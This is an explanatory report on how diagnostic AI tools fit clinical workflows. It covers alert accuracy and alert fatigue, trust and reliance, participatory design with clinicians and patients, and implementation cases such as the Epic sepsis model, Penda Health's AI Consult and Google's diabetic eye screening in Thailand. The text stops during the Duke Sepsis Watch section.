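# Designing diagnostic AI with clinicians, patients and carers, and how workflow fit affects safe use

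## Diagnostic AI, clinical workflow, and trust versus reliance

Diagnostic AI is software that uses a learned model to detect, suggest, rank or rule out a diagnosis, or to flag a patient at risk. It is one kind of clinical decision support, which covers any computer tool that gives a clinician advice or warnings about a particular patient. ONC's *Clinical Decision Support*, a guide from the US government's health-IT office, also includes order sets, documentation templates and reminders in this category.

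Developers usually show that a model works by validation: they measure its accuracy on cases with known answers, mostly without a clinician acting on the output. The tool then has to enter a workflow, the sequence of tasks, people, places and handovers that makes up a patient's care in practice. Workflow fit is the degree to which the tool's timing, inputs, display and demands match that sequence. Many tools do well in validation and then disappoint in clinics, where staff ignore them, trust them too far or struggle to fit them into the day. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, call this the model-implementation gap, and argue that it now holds medical AI back more than the quality of the models does. (They work for a Kenyan clinic chain and for OpenAI, so they have a stake in the claim.)

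### Three tools and one patient

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women in which AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the usual reading by two radiologists, with no rise in false alarms.

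Risk alerts appear without anyone asking for them. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the US medical-records company Epic Systems, estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days. It scores each emergency and hospital patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and a score above the hospital's chosen threshold sets off an alert. Version 2 was running in 731 US hospitals by August 2025, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

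AI Consult, the tool that Korom and colleagues describe, advises clinicians on a whole consultation. It uses a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and can read clinical notes and answer in ordinary language. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, runs it in the background of the patient record. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the clinician may open or leave, and a red pop-up blocks the screen until the clinician acknowledges it.

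NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy seen at Penda with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer who sees patients independently but is not a doctor, thought he had a cold. She then saw a yellow prompt from the AI tool to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard a whoosh, and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect and started treatment.

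*Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (Khan, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) divides a path like the boy's into access, history taking, physical examination, testing, assessment, referral and follow-up. Clinicians could use a risk score as soon as someone has measured his temperature and pulse. AI Consult runs at five points: after the vital signs and main complaint, after the history and examination, when the clinician orders tests, at the diagnosis, and at the treatment plan. Clinicians would use an imaging tool only at testing, perhaps when the specialist scanned his heart. None of these tools affects whether a family reaches the clinic in time or keeps the specialist's appointment. One of the definitions of diagnostic error that Khan and colleagues collect includes failing to explain the diagnosis to the patient, so by that definition an error can still occur after a correct prompt.

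The boy's case shows where a prompt can act, but not how often it helps. In a randomised trial of the same tool with 9,691 patients, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues found better diagnoses in the notes but no significant fall in treatment failures (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*).

### Why an accurate model can produce mostly false alerts

Three numbers describe how well a tool separates ill patients from well ones. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients it flags. Specificity is the share of well patients it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of its alerts that are correct. Staff experience this last number directly, because they see the alerts but not the patients the tool did not flag.

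A tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 16 of the 20 ill patients in a group of 1,000 and miss 4. It would also flag 98 of the 980 who are well, so 16 of its 114 alerts (14%) would be correct. On a ward where 200 of 1,000 patients are ill, the same tool would give 160 true alerts and 80 false ones, so 67% of its alerts would be correct.

| | 20 ill in 1,000 | 200 ill in 1,000 |
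|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 16 | 160 |
| Missed patients | 4 | 40 |
| False alerts | 98 | 80 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 14% | 67% |

In general, with *p* for the share of patients who are ill:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

The model is the same in both columns and would have the same validation report. But staff in the first setting check seven patients to find one who is ill, while staff in the second check three to find two. A team that has seen only the validation figures cannot tell which of these workloads to expect.

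The figures in the first column are close to those seen in practice. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the Epic model silently in three Boston-area hospitals, where sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays. At the threshold Epic recommends for a first evaluation, sensitivity was 62%, specificity 87.6% and positive predictive value 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. These results use one score per stay, but the software produces a new score every 15 minutes. When the researchers evaluated the scores hourly, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, they counted 24 false alerts for each true one.

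The worked example simplifies by keeping sensitivity and specificity constant while the illness rate changes. In practice, they vary too. Wong and colleagues studied the Epic model in four US health systems and set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The score needed for that ranged from 14 to 37, specificity from 83% to 96%, and predictive value from 13% to 26%. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the lowest sepsis rate of the four but a better predictive value than the University of Michigan, because the model was much more specific at MetroHealth. Wong and colleagues suspect that sepsis is harder to distinguish in Michigan's patients because they are sicker and more complicated. A hospital therefore can't work out its false-alert burden from its illness rate alone and has to measure it.

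### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing warnings because too many of them are useless. When six alerts in seven are wrong, a clinician who dismisses all of them is right six times in seven but misses the one true warning. Clinicians override more than 90% of medication alerts in some hospitals, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026), and once overriding becomes automatic, they overlook true warnings as well.

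False alerts are only part of the cause of alert fatigue. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia, several of whom described clearing pop-ups without reading them. The doctors often mentioned timing. For example, an alert about a patient's resuscitation plan might appear when a doctor had opened the chart to do something else, and the doctor would close it even if it was valid. Some also counted the effort of working out what a complicated alert meant as fatigue. A high override rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because the overrides may be correct. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) includes duplicate messages and known exceptions among the legitimate reasons for overriding an alert.

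An obvious remedy is to silence repeat alerts for some hours, but this may make the model worse at identifying patients at risk. Wong and colleagues calculated that an eight-hour silence after each alert would cut the volume substantially without making the remaining alerts any more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same rule, the model's ability to rank patients who would develop sepsis above those who would not fell from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than chance. They think this is probably because an early false alert silences a later one that would have mattered.

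### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the belief that a tool will serve its user well. Reliance is behaviour, what the user does with the tool's advice, such as following it, adapting it or setting it aside. Trust and reliance often occur together, but a rushed clinician may follow a tool she doubts, and one who trusts a tool may set aside its advice because it arrived after she had sent the patient to the pharmacy.

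Whether reliance is a good thing depends on whether the advice was right, which gives four cases.

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician sets the advice aside |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Advice is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

Overreliance, also called automation bias, is following a tool's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is disregarding it when it is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026) use the same definitions in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, and warn against measuring only how often people agree with a tool. If a tool is right in 95 of 100 cases and a clinician always accepts its advice, she has perfect agreement and 95% accuracy but catches none of the five errors. Overreliance can also occur when the tool gives no advice, as when a clinician takes the absence of an alert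 as reassurance about an ill patient the tool missed.

Underreliance can be just as marked. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 223 dermatologists judge images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, then see AI advice, then answer again. Where the first answer was wrong and the advice right, the dermatologists switched only 10% of the time. Where the first answer was right and the advice wrong, they held to it in 86% of cases. Their accuracy rose by one percentage point. That was an online task with no patient waiting, but something similar turns up in the Nairobi trial. An expert panel rated 918 of 1,000 pieces of red-alert advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate; clinicians followed 195 of the 1,000 fully, 573 in part and 232 not at all. (Partial following has no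 cell in the table, and it was the commonest response.)

Much of the research on these tools asks people how they feel about the tool, which doesn't show whether they rely on it appropriately. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found that 57 of 140 healthcare studies measured trust. Of those, 41 used self-report and only six checked whether trust matched the tool's correctness. An increase in clinicians' reported trust may be good or bad, depending on how often the tool errs.

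### The decisions in which users could have a say

Designing a diagnostic AI tool involves a series of choices, many of which concern clinical work more than computing. Clinicians, patients and carers could have a say in each choice, from answering an interviewer's questions to sharing the decision.

- The problem. A sepsis alert adds little if the doctor has already ordered antibiotics, so Wong and colleagues also timed the alerts against the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. Somebody has to decide whether the aim is to predict an illness or to catch the cases that staff miss.
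- The data and labels. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered both cultures and antibiotics. A patient whom nobody suspected, and nobody treated, goes down as well.
- The model's inputs. The first Epic model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, and so drew on suspicions that clinicians already had. The second gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and at Michigan 30% of sepsis cases fell into that gap.
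- The alert threshold. Suppose a higher threshold moves the tool in the worked example to 60% sensitivity and 96% specificity. With 20 ill patients in 1,000, false alerts drop from 98 to 39, and the tool misses eight ill patients instead of four. Statistics can't settle whether that is a good trade.
- The timing. Penda first tried running AI Consult when a patient moved on to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to retract, so Penda moved the check to the moment the clinician leaves a field in the record. It also preferred a fast model to slower ones that reason at more length.
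- The display. An earlier AI Consult waited for the clinician to press a button, and clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. The version that runs unasked needed its own repairs. In testing, acknowledging one red alert could trigger another, and red alerts for gaps in the patient's history came so often that Penda relaxed the standard.
- Who responds. An alert can go to the treating doctor, to a nurse who screens it at the bedside, or to a team that reviews flagged patients together. Wong and colleagues recommend the screening nurse or the team meeting as ways to sort true alerts from false.

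### Four views of how to make these tools safe

One view is that developers should specify the tool together with clinicians, patients and carers, who know things about the problem that are missing from the data. Another is that the tool matters less than the work around it, so hospitals should reorganise roles, responses and handovers before they expect any benefit. A more sceptical group would test clinicians and the tool together on cases where its advice is wrong, before patients depend on them. A fourth view is that AI and clinicians should have separate tasks, so that nobody has to decide case by case whether to trust the AI's advice.

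The disagreements concern four questions. Do tools designed with their users perform better than tools designed without them? Does workflow fit change what clinicians do and how patients fare? Does a smooth fit make clinicians rely too much on a tool by removing the moment when they would have stopped to check? Can clinicians speak for patients and carers in the design, or do patients and carers want something else?

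## The case for specifying the tool with its users

In participatory design, the people who will use a tool or be affected by it help make decisions about it as well as giving their opinions. Supporters make two arguments for using this approach on diagnostic AI, and either could hold without the other.

One argument is that users know things the data doesn't show. A patient record contains what someone had the time and a reason to write down, in whatever fields the software offers. Rambach, Gleim and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, point out that nurses notice subtle changes in a patient's behaviour over hours of continuous care, and that hospital systems do not always store such observations in a form a model can use. A model trained on those records has the same gap, and its developer can't see it from the data. Penda's clinicians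 also knew that AI Consult's advice at first came too late in the visit, which no accuracy figure would have shown.

The other argument is about fairness. Wherever a team sets an alert threshold, missed cases harm patients and staff deal with most of the false alarms, though patients get the needless blood tests. Developers who choose the threshold by themselves impose their judgement on people who never agreed to it, even if they choose well.

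Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, call these the instrumental and normative motives for participation. If co-designed tools turned out to work no better than others, the knowledge argument would be much weaker, but the fairness argument would still hold. Someone who cares only about results could also drop participation as soon as developers found a cheaper way to get the same knowledge, such as hiring a nurse.

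### From trade unions to hospital wards

Participatory design grew out of projects that Scandinavian researchers ran with trade unions in the 1970s. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the unions feared computers would replace skilled workers or take the skill out of their jobs. Employers had already automated routine work and were now turning to work that needed training or craftsmanship. The workers mostly wanted influence over how employers introduced the machines, and did not try to block them. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes the goal as workplace democracy. Workers learned about the new technology so that their unions could bargain over it, and they gained more control over wages and the allocation of tasks.

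The movement reached hospitals in the 1980s, when the Norwegian researchers Gro Bjerknes and Tone Bratteteig developed computer systems with nurses in the Florence project. At the time, automation was raising doubts about the quality of nursing work.

Two ideas from this period still shape the field. The first is mutual learning, in which designers study how people work while those people learn what the technology could do. The second is the "tool perspective", the idea that a computer should be an instrument under a skilled worker's control, whereas the prevailing view treated technology as a system that workers had to fit. A sepsis score that a nurse looks up when she is worried about a patient is a tool in this sense, while one that pages her and times her response is closer to what the unions feared.

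Large American companies adopted the methods in the same decades for a different reason, which Birhane and colleagues describe as economic efficiency. Involving office workers led to better products at lower cost, whether or not the workers benefited. "Co-design" is often used in this weaker sense, to mean that users and developers met, without specifying who made the decisions.

### Consult, include, collaborate, own

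Delgado and colleagues drew on nine traditions, including product design and theories of democracy, to build a scale with four modes of participation. The table applies the scale to the threshold for a sepsis alert.

| Mode | What users do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | Give their views, after which developers decide | Nurses say in a survey how many false alerts they would accept |
| Include | Discuss options that developers have drawn up | Nurses and former patients debate three thresholds |
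| Collaborate | Create options together with developers | They propose a low threshold, with a nurse to screen each alert |
| Own | Run the process and decide its outcome | They decide whether the hospital should have a sepsis alert at all |

A single project can sit at several points on this scale, because Delgado and colleagues apply it separately to why people take part, who they are, what is open to change and what form the sessions take. A team might collaborate with nurses on the screen layout but give them no say in the model. Delgado and colleagues want teams to say in advance how much influence they are offering, but don't hold that every project should aim for ownership.

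*Critical conversations* (Collins, Fackler and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan for a chatbot that would take a child's medical history from the family in intensive care. The plan starts from the "collaborate" mode, with families and staff creating and evaluating the chatbot alongside the developers, and a core group staying for the whole project. The developers would recruit families who have already been through intensive care, since those with a child there now are under too much stress, and might use comic strips to draw ideas out of children. Once the chatbot was running, families would approve or correct its summary before the doctors saw it. This is only a plan, and Collins and colleagues concede that people will struggle to steer the design of a tool they have probably never seen in that setting.

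### What users can change at each step

A full co-design process runs from watching people work to revising a finished tool. Users' scope to change the design tends to shrink along the way, because each step settles decisions that the next one depends on.

Designers start by following a nurse through a shift or mapping a patient's path through the department, and staff correct their understanding of the work. Staff may point out, for example, that the nurse makes a decision that the written procedure gives to the doctor.

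When the team then defines the problem, users can change what the tool is for or conclude that they don't need one. Emergency nurses might say that doctors suspect sepsis early enough and that the delay is in getting blood to the laboratory. Even an accurate prediction model would then be the wrong purchase.

The next step is choosing the data and variables. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, recorded what changed at this step and why. They built simple risk scores from clinical notes. An LLM read the notes and proposed yes-or-no questions about each patient, and the software kept the questions that best predicted the outcome. After each round, a small team of clinical staff and data scientists spent one to two hours reviewing the result, then changed the instructions, the data or the selection rule.

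One team, which included a single paediatric emergency clinician, studied children with head injuries at two campuses of a Californian children's hospital. Because CT scans expose children to radiation, the score was meant to help identify which children had a brain injury and so needed a scan. The accuracy column gives the AUC, the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen injured child above a randomly chosen uninjured one (0.5 is chance).

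| Round | AUC | What the team noticed | What it changed for the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | "Brain bleed" was a predictor, though doctors usually learn of a bleed from the scan; another question picked up how staff wrote their notes | Removed children who already had scan results; required questions about the patient |
| 2 | 0.90 | A normal score on a coma scale raised the predicted risk | Required each question to move the risk in the direction medical knowledge suggests |
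| 3 | 0.90 | The AUC was 0.93 at one campus and 0.71 at the other | Gave the two campuses equal weight |
| 4 | 0.91 | The campus figures were now 0.93 and 0.80 | Stopped |

The first model had the highest AUC but was the least usable, because many of the children had come from another hospital with a diagnosis already in their notes, and the model had used that information. Removing these children from the data lowered the AUC, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have thought the clinical review had made the model worse.

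A second team, working with an anaesthetist, predicted kidney injury after general surgery. Its first model used only the patient's characteristics and reached an AUC of 0.60. The team objected that the type of operation often matters more, the anaesthetist suggested further risk factors, and the second model reached 0.70. Because two clinicians might answer vague questions differently, the team then asked for precise definitions with examples, and the third model reached 0.73. On patients from a later period, the three models scored 0.61, 0.77 and 0.76, so the gain came with the second model. The team tested users' suggestions against the data and could reject them. The anaesthetist also suspected that the medicines patients take at home would help, for example, but none of the ten questions in the final model is about them.

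It is hard to say how much of the improvement the clinicians caused. Feng and colleagues credit most changes to the team, and the data scientists came up with the rule about the direction of risk. For comparison, they built models from a one-off list of risk factors with no rounds of review, which reached 0.88 for head injury and 0.70 for kidney injury. An AI search tool for doctors stood in for a human expert, supplying the kidney list and part of the head injury list, so the comparison is between repeated and one-off input and doesn't show what happens without clinicians. The gaps of 0.03 are also modest. Both teams came from one institution. They worked with past records containing similar numbers of ill and well patients, so the results give little indication of how many false alarms a ward would get.

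Designers then make prototypes, from paper sketches to working screens. Users talk through what they see and can change the wording, the layout and the explanation shown with a score. In one project that Rambach and colleagues reviewed, the researchers ran separate walkthroughs for doctors and nurses to reduce the effect of hierarchy on what people said.

In simulated use, staff try the tool on realistic cases before it is used with patients. The developers of a system for treating depression had doctors use it with actors playing patients, and the sessions led to changes in the tool and in the training material for clinicians. At this stage, users can still change when advice appears and how it interrupts a conversation. If they discover that the tool predicts the wrong thing, the team has to go back several steps and may have no money left to do so.

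In revision, the team repeats the earlier steps using what it has learned. Ideally, this continues after launch, as when Penda relaxed the standard that had produced too many red alerts. Rambach and colleagues found no study with systematic evidence from routine care, so published work on co-design largely stops before this stage.

### Defining transparency in Geneva

Users can also help write requirements that apply to many tools. Regulators and technical experts usually decide what transparency in medical AI should mean. In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, Bjelogrlic, Amaro and colleagues (2026) asked 31 people at Geneva University Hospitals what it should mean. The participants included 11 health professionals, four patient partners, a parent, an informal carer and three medical students. They met in mixed groups for six one-hour workshops, each building on the last.

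1. Participants wrote down what they liked and disliked about AI and what transparency meant to them. The organisers gave them no definition, and 13 of the 29 who answered a questionnaire had never come across the idea.
2. They sorted 26 possible requirements, which the organisers had taken from a Swiss standard, the EU's AI Act and a Stanford index, into essential, useful and accessory. The organisers kept 18.
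3. They rated how much transparency they would need before accepting AI in five situations, from a public chatbot to a treatment recommendation.
4. They repeated the ratings after a briefing of up to 20 minutes on what technical explanations of AI can and cannot do.
5. Lawyers answered the questions that had come up about liability, consent and medical secrecy.
6. Participants voted on concrete solutions and could suggest changes or alternatives.

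The right to have a human review an automated decision ranked first, with 84% of participants calling it essential. An explanation of the factors behind a result, documentation of the training data and a statement of the model's confidence followed at 68% each. Participants required more transparency as AI involvement deepened, from an average of 6.5 out of 10 for the chatbot to 7.7 for treatment advice. The briefing changed these averages by at most 0.25 points, while individual answers typically varied by two to four points.

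Participants changed the agenda as well as the ranking. Data confidentiality and patient consent were not in the original set, but participants kept raising them, so the organisers added them for the last workshop. Participants accepted 79 of the 151 solutions as they stood and rejected two. One rejected solution was to record the AI's involvement in the prescription or care plan, which someone investigating an error would probably want to see. Sharing decisions with users can mean accepting some that a safety engineer would not have made.

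The participants were volunteers at one hospital, and Bjelogrlic and colleagues present the numbers as a demonstration of their method. The study measured what people said they wanted, and wanting human review doesn't show that the reviewer would catch the AI's mistakes. The hospital has not yet built the accepted solutions into its tools or tested whether staff then rely on those tools more appropriately.

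### How much influence users get in practice

Most projects give users far less influence than these examples did. Rambach and colleagues searched four databases for studies from 2012 onwards in which clinical staff took part in developing, testing or introducing AI-based decision support. They screened 4,318 records, read 64 papers in full and kept 37. Few researchers call their work participatory, so the reviewers also included studies that only consulted staff.

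Doctors took part in nearly all of the 37 projects. By the review's citations, nurses took part in 16 studies and therapists in five. Participants usually belonged to the profession that would use the tool. People in neighbouring parts of the patient's care took part less often, even where the tool would plausibly affect them, and only a minority of projects included patients or carers. Most teams involved people at a single stage, typically design or evaluation, and few involved them throughout. Time was a common obstacle, and only five studies reported paying participants or giving them protected time.

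Users mainly influenced the visible parts of the tool, such as its displays and explanations. In six of the 37 studies, clinicians helped to identify variables for the model, but developers generally chose the model and algorithm themselves. Participants raised bias directly in only four studies, citing concerns such as uneven performance across patient groups and overly generic recommendations. In most of the others there is no sign that anyone discussed bias with users, although clinicians are well placed to know which patients the records describe badly.

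Rambach and colleagues don't say how many projects went no further than consultation, but they write that "several" would fail a strict definition of participation, and that in several the main activity was an interview, a focus group or a usability test. Only eight studies used terms such as co-design, co-creation or participatory design, and the labels were a poor guide to what happened in the sessions. The reviewers warn that the reports lack detail. A team may have discussed bias and left it out of the paper, so the figure of four could be too low. They did not grade the quality of the studies.

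Delgado and colleagues had found much the same in 80 papers on participatory AI, in fields from education to content moderation. Users shaped the interface in all 80 projects, but they could influence the model itself (its type, variables, objective or decision threshold) in only eight. Eight projects involved them in setting the system's scope and purpose. Users could not decide against using AI in any of the projects, partly because a project that dropped AI would not have been included in the review. Most teams that asked for people's preferences did so only once.

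### The charge of token participation

Critics of this practice think weak participation can do harm. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn of "participation-washing". They compare it to the public workshops some cities require before approving a building project, where the experts may ignore what people say. They also argue that much participation in AI is unpaid labour that nobody acknowledges, including the work of fitting a new tool into a hospital's routine. By that reasoning, a nurse who gives up her lunch break for a design session and then spends her shifts working around the tool's faults has done unacknowledged work both times.

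Birhane and colleagues describe how powerful institutions have borrowed legitimacy in this way before. British colonial administrators in Africa governed through local chiefs, which gave their rule an appearance of participation. A French poster from May 1968 conjugates the verb "to participate" through every person and ends with "they profit". In medicine, a company could show a few doctors three versions of a screen, advertise the product as designed with clinicians, and point to the workshop when someone asks who chose the threshold.

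Some of the researchers Delgado and colleagues interviewed defended modest efforts at participation. One admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but thought this better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues disagree, arguing that a little participation can be worse than none if it takes from participants without giving anything back, strengthens those who already dominate, or uses up the chance for a fuller process.

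Participatory designers largely accept the criticism, but reply that it describes a departure from their tradition. Elmqvist and colleagues argue that designers have to connect workshops to the places where an organisation makes its decisions. Users should have a say from a system's conception through its training and deployment to its later changes. Sloane and colleagues suggest paying people for their contribution, letting them opt out, and fitting each consultation to its setting. These remedies suggest two questions for any project that claims to be participatory. What did users change that the developers had not planned, and could users have stopped the project? The Geneva workshops do well on the first question, but few of the projects in either review would do well on the second.

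Meaningful influence over a model need not take months of a clinician's time. Feng and colleagues' teams needed only three or four rounds of one to two hours each. It does require developers who are willing to reopen the data. Critics could still argue that busy hospitals will never grant this much influence, and the obstacles that Rambach and colleagues report give them some support.

Birhane and colleagues also argue that a cost-benefit analysis will undervalue participation because many of its benefits, such as a sense of empowerment, are gradual and intangible. This defence is reasonable for the fairness argument but weak for a diagnostic tool promoted as safer because users helped to design it, since researchers can count missed diagnoses and ignored alerts. Trials of co-designed chatbots have begun to compare results.

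The participatory view also has a limit that better workshops won't remove, because hospitals increasingly buy tools that are already trained or build on general-purpose LLMs. Elmqvist and colleagues, who strongly support participatory design, accept that no community process can realistically overcome the barriers of capital and scale in training such models. They place most of their hope in people adapting trained models to local use. Penda's staff could influence when AI Consult ran and how often it interrupted them. A hospital that switches on the Epic sepsis model can likewise ask its nurses and patients about the threshold and the response, but the vendor has already chosen the variables.

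## The case for reorganising work around the tool

Many implementation researchers, who study how hospitals bring new treatments and technologies into everyday use, think a diagnostic tool's safety is mostly determined after the developers finish the model, when managers decide who receives its output, who does the extra work and who answers for mistakes. They give less weight to who took part in the design workshop. A hospital that buys a tool such as the Epic sepsis model can still decide whether a nurse checks each alert and has enough time to do so.

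These researchers often work from a framework called NASSS (non-adoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability). Besides the technology, it includes the value people expect from the tool, the staff and patients who would have to accept it, the organisation's capacity to change, and the policies and budgets around it. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, applied the framework to English hospitals that were buying AI for chest scans. Many of the obstacles they found, such as overstretched staff and incompatible computer systems, had already appeared in research on other innovations. If that holds elsewhere, a hospital can foresee many of the problems without any knowledge of machine learning.

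### Where the benefit gets lost

The gap between validation and practice has three parts. One is that the patients and their data differ from those the developers used. Illness looks different in a specialist centre than in a community hospital, and two hospitals may record the same illness differently. The model then ranks patients less accurately, and the share of alerts that are false also changes with how common the illness is.

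The inputs are also poorer in the clinic than in the study. Developers tend to train and test on sharp images and complete records, while a clinic may be taking images in a dim room or still waiting for a blood test result. The model then gives a worse answer, or none.

The last is that no one is able to act on the output. A correct warning helps a patient only if it reaches someone with the time, authority and means (an available scanner, for example) to act on it.

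These losses multiply:

patients helped = patients with the disease × share with usable inputs × sensitivity × share acted on in time

Suppose 100 patients have the disease, the tool gets usable inputs for 80 of them, its sensitivity is 90%, and staff act in time on half of its correct alerts. The tool then correctly flags 72 patients, and staff act in time for 36 of them.

| | Usable inputs | Flagged | Acted on in time |
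|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80 | 72 | 36 |
| Better model (95% sensitivity) | 80 | 76 | 38 |
| Better response (staff act on three in four) | 80 | 72 | 54 |

In this invented example, improving the model helps two more patients, while improving the response to its alerts helps 18 more. The result depends on where the process misses the most patients. If staff already acted on nearly every alert, improving the model would be the better choice. The calculation also doesn't account for patients whom clinicians would have identified without the tool.

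### Different patients and data

Epic's first sepsis model, released in 2018, was much less accurate than Epic had reported, regardless of how ward staff responded to it. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the model when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays, and the model's AUC was 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, it set off alerts on 18% of patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. By those figures, only about one in eight alerted patients had sepsis. The model also found few patients with sepsis whom clinicians had missed (7%).

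Some of the shortfall arose because Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but called its definition imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. A billing code records that a patient had sepsis at some point in the stay, but it is a poor guide to when the sepsis began, and a warning has to come before that.

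Tuttle and colleagues list outside tests of the same model with AUCs ranging from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, this version is trained on each hospital's own past patients and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Andrew Wong, first author of the Michigan study, also led the later test of both versions on the same patients in four health systems. The first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and the second's from 0.82 to 0.92. The second was also better on every other measure at every site. Even so, Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

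This history only partly supports the implementation researchers. They are right that a hospital has to test the tool on its own patients. But the four health systems kept their workflows the same and changed only which model triggered the alerts, so the improvement came from a better model rather than from reorganisation. No one yet knows whether patients benefited, because Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths or other outcomes.

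### Poorer inputs than in the study

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, which treatment can often prevent if the damage is found in time. Thailand has about 1,500 ophthalmologists for about 4.5 million people with diabetes. In many clinics, a nurse photographs each patient's eyes and emails the pictures to a specialist, often in batches covering several weeks, and the results take another week or two. Google had built a deep-learning system that could read the photographs on the spot.

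*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) is a study of nurses using a deep learning system for eye screening. The team visited 11 clinics over eight months to observe screening and interview the nurses. Many nurses could tell that an eye was abnormal but not how serious the damage was, so an immediate reading was clearly useful. Some also hoped the system would back up their assessments, which doctors tended to dismiss.

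Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and set it to reject any image below a quality threshold, to avoid unreliable diagnoses. The nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. MIT Technology Review reported in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) that the model rejected more than a fifth of their images, and nurses lost time retaking or editing them. The system also had to upload each image for processing, and several clinics had slow connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that she and her colleagues had screened only ten in the first two hours.

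Under the study's rules, patients whose images were rejected were automatically referred to a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some would lose a day's pay or had no car. Nurses were frustrated when they could see no sign of disease in the rejected image. Rejecting blurred images was a cautious choice for the model's accuracy, but the referral rule made it a burden on patients.

Google's researchers then changed the rule but not the model. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that eye specialists would review each rejected image alongside the patient's records and decide whether the journey was necessary. This is probably the clearest success for the implementation view in the four cases, although it gave work back to the specialists whose shortage had prompted the project.

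Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues later reported accuracy results in *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, which covers 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate at detecting disease that threatened sight. Specialists re-read every image as a safeguard, so the study doesn't show how safe the system would be on its own. Of the patients screened, 31.5% received a referral, including those with unreadable images or poor vision. A commentary on the study, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, notes that slow internet and camera problems persisted, and argues that success depends more on the local health system's means to act than on accuracy.

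Missing inputs are a problem in rich hospitals too. The second Epic model leaves a gap when there is no early blood count, and that gap covered 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan but only 9.8% at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Wong and colleagues link the differences to patient numbers, laboratory access and the way each hospital organises its work. Hiring someone to draw blood when patients arrive might therefore extend the model's coverage more than retraining it would.

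### No one placed to act

*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* describes how clinicians, administrators and data scientists at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina designed the response to a sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, while the model was still in development. The model, trained on 42,000 hospital stays, predicted which patients would develop sepsis within four hours. A web application listed the patients in the emergency department. A nurse from the rapid response team, which normally attends patients who deteriorate suddenly, watched the list and phoned the emergency doctor about anyone at high risk.

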